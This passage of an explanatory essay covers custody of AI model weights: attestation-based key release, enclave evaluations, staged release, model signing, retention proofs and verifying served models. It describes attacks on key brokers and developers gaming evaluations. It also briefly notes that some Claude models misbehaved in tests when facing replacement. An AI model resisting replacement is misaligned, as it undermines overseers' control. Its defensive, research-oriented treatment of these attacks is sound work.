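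The developer, or a service acting for it, compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If a customer has altered the program so that it copies the decrypted weights to a disk, the processor will sign a measurement that is not on the list, and the customer will not get the key.

The customer might instead record valid evidence before altering the program and send it again afterwards. To prevent this, the checker first sends a random number, or nonce, which the evidence must include. If today's number is 4821 and tomorrow's is 9077, evidence recorded today will fail tomorrow. (Real nonces are much longer.)

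### NVIDIA's reference design

The chip company NVIDIA has published a design for running one company's model on another company's machines. Its enclave is a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the hardware shields from the physical machine's operator. Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so both the GPU and the main processor need protection. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also calls for a verifier to check the evidence, a service to store and release keys, and a log. Its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps in order.

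1. The model's provider builds and signs a software image, which is a complete copy of everything the virtual machine will run. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy stating when the key may be released. It then loads the key and the policy into an on-site key-management service.
2. The operator sets up the hardware, switches the GPU into its confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the provider's image.
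3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
4. Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the image, all tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the expected values and the policy.
6. The key service confirms who is asking and what the verifier found, and sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine reads the weights inside its protected memory and begins to answer users.

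The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware), disabled security features and a GPU in the wrong state. If anything fails to match, the system must "fail closed", meaning it withholds the key. The log records each attestation and key release, but no prompts, answers, weights or keys.

The provider can make the policy as strict as it likes, for instance by accepting only one version of the firmware. But a machine receives the whole key if it meets every condition and nothing otherwise, so meeting most of the conditions does not give it part of the key and leave it to search for the rest.

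NVIDIA describes attestation as "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". That is true of terms a machine can measure, such as which program runs on which chip. But attestation alone does not enforce any limits the contract may place on what the customer uses the model for.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In NVIDIA's design, the provider alone writes the policy. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models inside enclaves, released an open standard under which two parties sign the policy. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, attributes the demand for the standard to customers who want to run AI developers' most valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing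 its contract. Enclaves already protected customers' data from model suppliers, and OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that the new standard "protects the model from the customer".

Siddique describes the standard, called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights, lists the approved measurements and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. Both the developer and the custodian, who runs the key-release service (the key broker), sign it. The broker keeps its own record of which manifest is in force, to prevent a customer from substituting a more lenient one signed with the customer's own keys.

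WCM also guards against a relay, in which a thief with an ordinary server asks the broker for the key, forwards the broker's nonce to a genuine enclave elsewhere, and passes the enclave's evidence back. The evidence is fresh and the measurement is on the list, so a simple broker would send the thief the key. Under WCM, the enclave generates a new key pair for each request and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The broker encrypts the model's key with that public key, so the thief receives a message that only the enclave can decrypt.

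Permission to run the model also expires unless the enclave renews it at set intervals. If renewal fails, the enclave must stop answering users and erase its key. If the interval is one hour and the enclave renews at 10:00, a model whose developer withdraws permission at 10:05 might keep running until 11:00. This works only if the enclave's software follows these rules and has a reliable clock. Siddique warns that a program's reported change of state does not prove that it has wiped the key from memory.

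OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Outsiders can try only a simulation, which runs as one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The reference software passed all 91 automated tests that come with the standard, but Siddique calls this a self-test, not an independent certification. Pogorelec says the tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public evidence therefore supports the logic of the rules, but only OPAQUE's own account supports the claim that they work on real hardware.

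### What a valid measurement leaves open

An approved measurement shows that the expected program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the developer approves software with a function that exports the weights, attestation will confirm that the customer is running that software, and the broker will release the key. Siddique writes that somebody must review the program beforehand for any way readable weights or keys could leave it.

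Attestation also does not restrict what people ask the model once it is running. Unless the approved software prevents it, a customer can ask harmful questions or collect the model's answers to train an imitation. A measurement of the program does not prove that the encrypted file contains the right model, so that needs a separate check.

A more serious limit, according to Pogorelec, is that the broker cannot distinguish a chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's private key. With that key, the attacker could sign the approved measurement on an ordinary computer and receive the model's key there. The broker checks whether the manufacturer has revoked the chip's certificate, but the manufacturer can revoke it only after somebody notices the theft. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves' protections, sometimes by physically attacking the chips, and a customer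 that keeps the machines in its own building has the physical access to attempt such attacks.

Someone who has the encrypted file and obtains the model's key this way can read all the weights immediately, without the search that partial key escrow would require.

### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

Enclaves can also protect two parties' secrets from each other. The questions a government institute uses to test a model for dangerous knowledge may be sensitive, and a developer that saw them could train the model to do well on the test. But the developer does not want to give the institute its weights.

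In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried a solution with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for research on private data. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the institute kept a set of biology questions and answers secret from Anthropic, which kept its model's weights secret from the institute. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model. Either side could veto any computation, and the enclave running the computation produced certificates showing that it had run only code both had approved.

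The trial used public material in place of real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019 and whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. The questions were a sample of only five rows from a public dataset, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the participants' own report, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues.

1. Each side put its secret on its own server, along with an invented substitute in the same format.
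2. A researcher wrote the test using the substitutes and submitted the code, with rules about what could go in, what could come out and how the test should run.
3. Both organisations read the code. They could also check the enclave's attestation for themselves. Then they signed their approval.
4. The real model and questions travelled over an encrypted channel to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100.
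5. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher alone, and shut down after removing whatever remained.

Anthropic's server therefore kept the model until both sides had agreed to a particular test. In NVIDIA's design, by contrast, the operator can have the encrypted weights before the key is released.

Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in place. Trask and colleagues report a much shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the test with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. People spent nearly all the rest reaching agreement. Trask and colleagues also cite a slowdown of less than 5% when the computation runs in a GPU enclave.

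With five rows and a model this small, neither time is much of a guide to how long it would take to test a frontier model. Beers and Toner think that the remaining obstacles are engineering problems and that researchers have already dealt with the fundamental ones. Trask and colleagues are more cautious. A large model needs many GPUs, and they say research is needed because the timing of messages between the GPUs might reveal something about the model. The researcher in the trial could also see the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). That did not matter with GPT-2, but a company would want to hide parts of its own model's design.

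The participants have since repeated the idea with a different developer and real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and the Singapore institute used its own. Neither tester saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers. OpenMined says the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone because its assets were public. The enclaves were in Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on the hardware to keep their prompts from Google.

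NIST also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's material. The agency expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

A tester in these arrangements gets answers to approved questions but never receives the weights, even in encrypted form. The two sides can agree to more or fewer tests, but the owner can refuse them all. Under key escrow, by contrast, a court could order the trustees to release a key against its owner's wishes. Beers and Toner see the owner's power to refuse as a problem that software cannot solve, and suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

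### Locking a model with several approvals

Proposals for "model locking" would apply a veto to the whole model, not just to one test. The weights would stay encrypted until an outside body, or several parties together, approved decryption. For example, a regulator might have to agree before a developer deployed a new model, or several governments might have to agree before any of them could run a model they had jointly funded.

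WCM has an element of this, because both the developer and the custodian sign the manifest. But they approve a policy in advance, and any machine that satisfies it can then obtain the key without further approval from either. The 2024 trial came closer, since both sides approved the particular computation. But it lasted for only one test, and Anthropic could have run GPT-2 elsewhere at any time.

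A lock can be made stricter or looser by changing how many parties must agree to release the key. If five institutes hold shares of the key under threshold sharing, requiring four approvals instead of three makes a dishonest release harder, but it also reduces the number of reluctant institutes needed to block a release from three to two. With either threshold, the final approval releases the complete key.

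Withholding the key restrains the developer only if it has no unencrypted copy of the weights, and training normally leaves it with one. Attestation can show what a particular enclave is running, but it cannot rule out a copy on a machine that has not been attested.

### Widening access in stages

Staged release needs no decryption key. The developer varies only who may use a model and what they may do with it.

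In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out three broad options for how far the government should control the last step, publishing the weights. The government could restrict the publication of powerful models' weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act on them, or accept and promote openness. The agency recommended monitoring because it did not think the evidence at the time justified restrictions.

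Later proposals would make the decision model by model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or precedent. It also observes that open-weight models match the capabilities of closed ones within a few months, which leaves little time to gather evidence between stages. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* would set stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and suggests that in future only verified users might have access to some weights. Conditional key release seems well suited to restricting access this way, since a verified user could run the model on its own machines without having readable weights to pass on.

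The AI company Thinking Machines has published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a developer's version, in which each kind of access serves a purpose.

| Kind of access | Who gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions through the developer's service | A small group of defenders | To find weaknesses and repair systems before others can exploit them |
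| Fine-tuning (further training) on the developer's machines | Vetted defenders | To build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Direct study of the model's inner workings | Vetted safety researchers | To learn how its safeguards fail and what it can do without them |
| A monitored service | The public | To see how people misuse it while the developer can still intervene |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | To let people own, run and change the model |

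The company cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of early access for defenders. Anthropic let a small group of trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, so they could prepare before the model reached the public.

Hosted fine-tuning gives users more access than querying a model, but less than having its weights. Users supply their own data and training methods, while the developer keeps the weights on its machines, monitors their use and can withdraw access. Thinking Machines, which runs such a service, argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness. It concedes that fine-tuning allows more misuse than querying alone, but considers it less risky than publishing the weights. WCM would put the weights on the customer's machines while still letting the developer refuse renewal. Thinking Machines does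 not include such a stage.

Its stages do not lead automatically to publication. It proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, and a model held back today might become safe to release once defences improve. Publication is the only stage that the developer cannot reverse. Permission under WCM can lapse, and a service can close a user's account, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

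Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its evidence came from its own tests, four outside organisations and an experiment in removing the model's safeguards. People who have a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so the company did this itself, then repeated its tests on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. The altered models were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

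That standard depends on what other developers have already published. If a rival released a much more dangerous model, the standard would allow Thinking Machines to release one like it. The company says such a finding is important but not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier.

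Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. A key broker can quickly check a measurement against a list, but somebody must still judge uncertain evidence to decide whether to widen access, and a mistake in the final stage cannot be undone.

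## 2025 and 2026: checking that a custodian holds the right weights

A public key determines its private key, so the trustees of the 1990s could check a deposit against the public key. A model that runs behind a website has no public counterpart to its weights. Customers receive only text, which doesn't identify the weights file that produced it. Unless the developer has published a commitment to the weights, a custodian who receives a two-terabyte file has nothing to check it against.

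If anyone can download the weights, the public file can serve as the reference. For other models, a custodian who says it has the right weights is claiming that the file has not changed since the deposit, that somebody still has all of it, that it is a working model of the kind the developer described, and that it is the model the developer's customers are using. Published methods support the claims about the file itself fairly easily, but it is much harder to show that the file matches the model in use.

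### An unchanged file

Hashes show whether a file has changed. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, issued a standard for signing them all together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this standard the developer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest once.

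If a two-terabyte model is split into 400 files of five gigabytes, the manifest needs 400 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 13 kilobytes. Changing a single weight changes the hash of the file that contains it. Editing the manifest to match would invalidate its signature.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, adds that a signer can hash each portion of a very large file separately, so that many processors can share the work. The signer can also combine all the hashes into one root hash that represents the whole model. If a developer published the root hash on the day it released a model, a later custodian could check a deposit against it.

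A signature proves who made a statement about a file, but not that the statement is true, so a signed model may still perform badly. If a signer turns out to have lied, the remedy is to stop trusting that signer. CoSAI distinguishes claims that a file is intact from claims about how the developer made it and claims about its properties, such as a test score. It recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication.

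Hashes also cannot show that two different files are versions of the same model. Developers often compress weights before deploying a model, by storing each number in fewer bits. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but its hash is completely different. If the developer deposits the original and serves the compressed version, the custodian needs a record connecting them. CoSAI wants producers to sign every altered version, so that the signatures link it to the versions it came from.

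### A file that somebody still has

A custodian who wrote down a file's hash on the day of the deposit could delete the file and still repeat the hash ten years later, so the hash does not prove that the file still exists. Proofs of retrievability prevent this by requiring the custodian to produce randomly chosen pieces of the file.

1. The holder adds redundancy to the file, so that any 90% of the result is enough to rebuild the original.
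2. The holder cuts the result into small blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. That hash is the file's fingerprint, which the holder registers publicly.
3. At each check, a fresh random number selects 200 blocks.
4. The holder produces those blocks, along with the few neighbouring hashes that anyone needs to recompute the fingerprint from them.

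A holder who has lost more than a tenth of the blocks has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. One who has lost fewer might pass, but can still rebuild the file. With blocks of four kilobytes, the answer is about a megabyte, however large the model is. The random number must be unpredictable, or the holder could keep only the blocks it would need. This version discloses the blocks it checks, but a zero-knowledge proof can avoid that by convincing the checker without revealing the data.

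A 2026 proposal called "proof of retention" would apply the technique to AI models that their developers have retired. The developer registers a fingerprint of the model when archiving it, then regularly posts a short proof that it still has the matching file. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the file's contents, and the file never leaves the developer.

The proposal's author estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. That is well under 0.1% of the training cost, and only 0.01% for a model that cost $100 million to train. The estimate appears to cover storage alone, so an auditor's fees would be extra.

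The proofs are partly meant to benefit future models. The author compares a retired model to a patient under anaesthetic, who trusts the doctors because medical institutions have backed doctors for a century. A long public record of retention might similarly give later models a reason to believe a developer's promises. Developers could start voluntarily, and standards bodies or regulators could adopt the practice later.

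The author calls the arrangement strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies, and it does avoid giving thieves another organisation to break into. But people also want escrow in case a developer goes bankrupt or refuses to cooperate, and a proof that the developer has the file does not let anyone else use it. If the proofs stopped, the public would know that something was wrong but could not recover the model.

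The author also admits that a developer could register a file of pure zeros and keep it, and every proof would succeed. The proofs would presumably also succeed if a developer archived real weights in encrypted form and then lost the key. The scheme needs an outside auditor to connect the fingerprint to a real model. The auditor could certify the original file during a safety evaluation without copying it. According to the author, the cryptography is ready for use, but the scheme still lacks an auditor.

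The proposal would make it possible to check a promise that Anthropic has already made. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, the company promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The promise also covers future models that have significant internal use. Anthropic wanted to be able to make old models available again, for users who valued them and for research. It also cited tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement, and the more speculative possibility that retirement matters to the models' welfare.

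Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commitment includes no outside check, so the public could not detect an unannounced deletion.

### A working model of the stated kind

The trustees in Bellare and Goldwasser's scheme could check a sealed key without reading it, but an auditor has to run a model to be sure that the custodian isn't holding a file of zeros. A custodian who can read the weights can run the model alone. If the custodian can't read them, the auditor can send prompts to the model inside a secure enclave, as in the British institute's trial with Anthropic.

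*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for Llama 3 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8%, so an auditor would easily notice if a developer had deposited the small one in place of the large one. A compressed copy of the large model, however, scored 77.8%. Test scores can therefore expose junk or a much weaker model, but they are a poor way to tell closely related models apart.

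The auditor can sign a statement that gives the score and the file's hash. Such a statement is one of the property claims that CoSAI describes. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to confirm that the score belongs to that file. However, the score provides little evidence of where the model came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats checking a model's evaluation results as a separate task from checking that its developer produced it as claimed.

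### The model that customers use

A developer might have an incentive to deposit a different model from the one it sells, or to submit a different one for testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a company could show evaluators a version that does well in safety tests and give customers a more commercially useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing else about it. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest company could use the same identifier for two models.

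One supporter of proof of retention suggests that developers post a first proof on the day a model goes into service. The fingerprint would then date from that day, and an auditor could later connect it to the model in use by checking the company's internal records or comparing answers.

#### Comparing answers

An auditor who can run the deposited model could put the same questions to it and to the public service. Identical answers would be good evidence that the weights match, but they are rare even when the service is honest, in part because models normally generate text with some randomness. Cai and colleagues turned that randomness off and sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models. The outputs still never matched exactly, probably because the services' hardware and software do the arithmetic slightly differently.

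Auditors therefore have to rely on statistics. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell compressed models' text from the originals', but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Another test could detect a compressed version of a large model, but not when the compressed version produced only a fifth of the answers.

Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word, provide much stronger evidence. But the service has to disclose them, and the auditor needs a reference copy of the model. Unlike ordinary customers of a closed model, a custodian who can run the deposited file has such a copy. A dishonest developer could still recognise likely test questions and send only those to the deposited model.

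These tests can also wrongly flag honest companies. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied coding services, whose operators may change the system prompt or switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning without changing the model. They ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B model in nine legitimate configurations and applied six existing tests. Every test wrongly flagged at least one configuration, and three flagged every configuration with reasoning switched off.

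Lu and colleagues' method lists the permitted configurations in advance and accepts the service only if a single configuration explains all the evidence. They measured how often a test rates a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service, where guessing would give 50%. Their method averaged over 99%, while every earlier method stayed below 77%.

For closed models, the method uses the developer's own service as its reference, which is suitable for catching a reseller who passes off a cheaper model. A custodian would have to use the deposited file as the reference, and the developer would have to disclose which configurations it runs. Even then, a match would show that the two models behave alike but would not show that they have the same weights.

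#### Attested and proved answers

Secure enclaves can provide more direct evidence if their attestation covers the weights as well as the program. Cai and colleagues found that running a small model in an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 reduced its throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and by about 15% with one. The developer has to agree to run its service this way, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

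Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and each answer comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation, because one random test can expose almost any error in a formula. For example, the false claim that (x + 2)(x + 3) equals x² + 6x + 6 passes a test at x = 0 but fails at x = 10, where the two sides are 156 and 166. Proof systems turn the model's calculation into much larger formulas of this kind and test them at random points.

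Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, which the company has since made open source. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proof hides the weights, and by default it covers only one token, the most likely next token after a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

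*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose proofs cover a whole reply, including the random word choices and the point where the reply stops. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, where anyone can recompute the commitment from the public file.

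*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only a random sample of the calculation. It adds only milliseconds of work for the developer, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of the same model with an older system. But each proof has to include the weights used in the sample, which is a drawback for a developer who wants to keep them secret.

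| Method | Model in the test | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave, measured by Cai and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Under 3% less output with 64 simultaneous requests |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About nine seconds of one H100's time for each 1,024-token passage |
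| *Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs* | Llama 2, 7 billion | Under 6 milliseconds, plus a 3.4-megabyte proof |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Such overheads would be hard to accept for every customer's question, but an auditor could accept them for proofs of a few hundred answers. At Sable's price, 500 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would cost $32.

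Both systems prove answers from a version of the model converted to use only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic varies between machines. The conversion changes some answers. In Solberg's test, the converted model's preferred next token differed from the original's about one time in seven. For FlashProve, the figure was between 7% and 9%. If the developer serves customers the original, the proofs do not cover the model customers use.

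*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by letting the developer keep its normal arithmetic and checking random pieces of it, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, and the work increases roughly in proportion. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

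A proof of this kind links an answer to a commitment, but someone still has to check that the commitment matches the deposited file. With Sable and an open model, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the results. FlashProve's commitment is designed to hide the weights, so the developer would presumably have to help the custodian or an auditor make that check.

### Inspectors from other countries

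Governments that limited AI by treaty would want similar assurances about each other's models, and would be even less willing to show their weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which agreements states could check. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

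Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common purpose. States could also verify transfers of AI chips, or of knowledge about AI's risks, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse. States cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, but the researchers expect that they could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, that could run confidential checks. Inspectors could then learn whether a model complied with a rule without seeing its weights.

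To confirm that a data centre runs only the deposited model, a foreign inspector would have to verify its computations. By this assessment, the inspector could not yet do so reliably if the state were determined to cheat.

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must also look for undeclared work in known data centres and for undeclared data centres. A developer could deposit one model honestly, prove every answer it gives and run a more dangerous one elsewhere. They describe three kinds of monitoring, which use security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power consumption. All three can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

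The methods closest to being ready are whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on thousands of chips would involve a large staff, but a false deposit might need only the few engineers who prepared the file.

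## Where a custodian of weights differs from a key escrow agent

Like a trustee of escrowed keys in the 1990s, a custodian of model weights would guard someone else's secret and release it under agreed conditions. But much of the reasoning behind partial key escrow relied on features of keys that weights lack.

### A key opens messages, but a model does work

Model weights are useful by themselves, whereas an escrowed key was useful only to someone who also had messages encrypted with it. A burglar who copied the Clipper floppy disks would still have had to tap his victims' telephones.

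A court that released a key could specify whose messages the police might read and from which dates. Limiting what somebody does with readable weights would be much harder. For example, an institute that obtained a model to test its hacking ability could also use it to hack.

The risk presumably falls on different people too. A user who deposits a key mainly risks her own privacy and that of the people who write to her. If a custodian lets a model with strong hacking abilities leak, the victims may be hospitals or banks that had no part in the deposit. The developer and the custodian could therefore accept an arrangement that is too dangerous for everyone else.

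### Ten models instead of a hundred million keys

Shamir's idea depended on there being many keys. At $10 a key, 1,000 wiretaps a year would cost the police $10,000, while 100 million keys would cost a would-be dictator $1 billion.

The same arithmetic suggests that a price per recovery would not work for frontier models. Suppose there are ten of them and a court orders the release of one. A thief would pay the same as the lawful recipient for one model, and only ten times as much for all ten. A price high enough to stop the thief would also stop the recipient, unless the recipient had much more money.

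A thief of model weights may well be richer than their custodian. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models, the company has frequently warned that foreign AI laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities. They do this by distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. A laboratory that trains its own large models already has the computers it would need to complete another developer's model. A $40 million bill for completing a model would deter a burglar, but perhaps not a rival laboratory or an intelligence agency. A public testing institute might find the bill harder to pay than either would.

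Every answer a model gives helps a rival imitate it through distillation, even if the custodian never makes a mistake. Key escrow has no close parallel, because reading many messages encrypted with a good cipher does not help anyone work out the key.

A thief who obtains most of a model can stop retraining it early and still have something useful, unlike a thief who gives up on a key search before finding the key.

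### New versions and old copies

Developers replace their models often. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used two Anthropic models as reference points, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. At that pace, a custodian would receive about four deposits a year from a single developer. That is far fewer than a key centre with millions of users would have had to list, but each deposit would need a new check, with no public counterpart to compare it against.

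Whether an outdated deposit matters depends on its purpose. Officials who want to test a model before its release have little use for the previous version, but a customer whose supplier has gone bankrupt could probably manage with a three-month-old model.

Old versions of a model also remain dangerous if they leak. A user whose key leaks can protect her next message by choosing a new key, but a developer whose weights leak can't make the stolen model work any less well by training a better one. An article in Just Security describes a model with published weights as "beyond anyone's power to withdraw". A readable copy stolen from a custodian would be just as hard to withdraw, though fewer people might have it at first.

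### How long a model stays ahead

An escrowed key can stay worth stealing for decades, because nobody but its owner has any reason to produce the same key and the recorded calls it decrypts can remain embarrassing. Model weights may lose their value to a thief sooner, because rivals are working to match the model. Some of those rivals publish their weights, so a thief who waits may be able to download a model that is just as good.

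AISI estimated how long he would have to wait for hacking ability. In mid-2026 it tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a compiled program does. The other used simulated networks, and its main example was a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

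| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, similar | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, similar | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, similar | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Claude Sonnet 4.5, better | Over 7 months |

AISI concludes that the leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In December 2025, AISI put the lag at about four to eight months in an estimate that was not limited to hacking, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

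The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many people already prefer open models. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

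These figures limit how much remaining work is worth imposing. If a thief took most of a model on its release day and needed a year of computing to complete it, he could probably download an open model of similar ability about halfway through. A custodian who can keep a model secret for seven months may therefore have protected most of its value.

That reasoning works only if the lag stays about the same. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no defenders. A model far ahead of its rivals is the one most worth stealing, and the average lag is a poor guide to how long its lead will last.

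### Holding the file and holding its key

A custodian who receives only encrypted weights stores a large file that it cannot read, while somebody else holds the key, which might be 32 bytes long. The key holder's role is close to that of a 1990s trustee. Five institutes could hold shares of the key, much as Micali's five judges would have done, and for each new version of the model the developer would send them another 32 bytes instead of another two terabytes. Systems that release a key only to approved hardware already separate the file from the key, though they act on a policy that the developer has signed, not on a court order.

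The key holder can also destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy useless. A custodian with readable weights can delete its file but cannot easily prove that no other copy exists.

A key escrow trustee in the 1990s would have held huge numbers of keys, most of them of little interest to anyone but their owners. A custodian of weights would hold a few keys, each of which might open a model that cost $100 million to train, so attackers could concentrate on them. Replacing a leaked key would not help if the thief had already copied the encrypted file, because the old key would still open that copy. The custodian also cannot tell from the key alone whether it opens the right model.

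### Software escrow

Businesses have used a private form of escrow for decades. A company that licenses important software usually receives a compiled program, which its computers can run but its staff cannot easily repair. If the supplier goes out of business, nobody can fix faults in the program. Under a software escrow contract, the supplier deposits the source code, which programmers write and edit, with an independent agent.

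The contract lists the events that allow the customer to obtain the code, typically including the supplier's insolvency and its failure to maintain the software as promised. The customer notifies the agent, who releases the code unless the supplier objects within a set time. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or a court usually decides. Once it has the code, the customer may use it to keep its own system working but normally may not sell or publish it.

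Software escrow benefits the customer, who gets insurance, and the supplier, who can sell to cautious buyers. Both have agreed to it. Key escrow was mainly for the police, who wanted to use it without the depositor's knowledge.

The same triggers could apply to weights. Anthropic's promise to preserve its public models lasts only as long as the company does, and a deposit released on insolvency would cover the company's failure.

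Software escrow agents can also check a deposit by rebuilding the program from the deposited code and comparing it with the copy the customer already runs. A custodian of weights often cannot do this, because a customer who uses a model through a website has no copy to compare.

The consequences of release also differ. A hospital that receives the source code of its appointment system needs programmers to use it, and the code is of little use to criminals. If the hospital received a frontier model's weights, it could run the model immediately. So could anyone who broke into its network, and a contract restricting the hospital to its own use would not bind them.

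### Access before release

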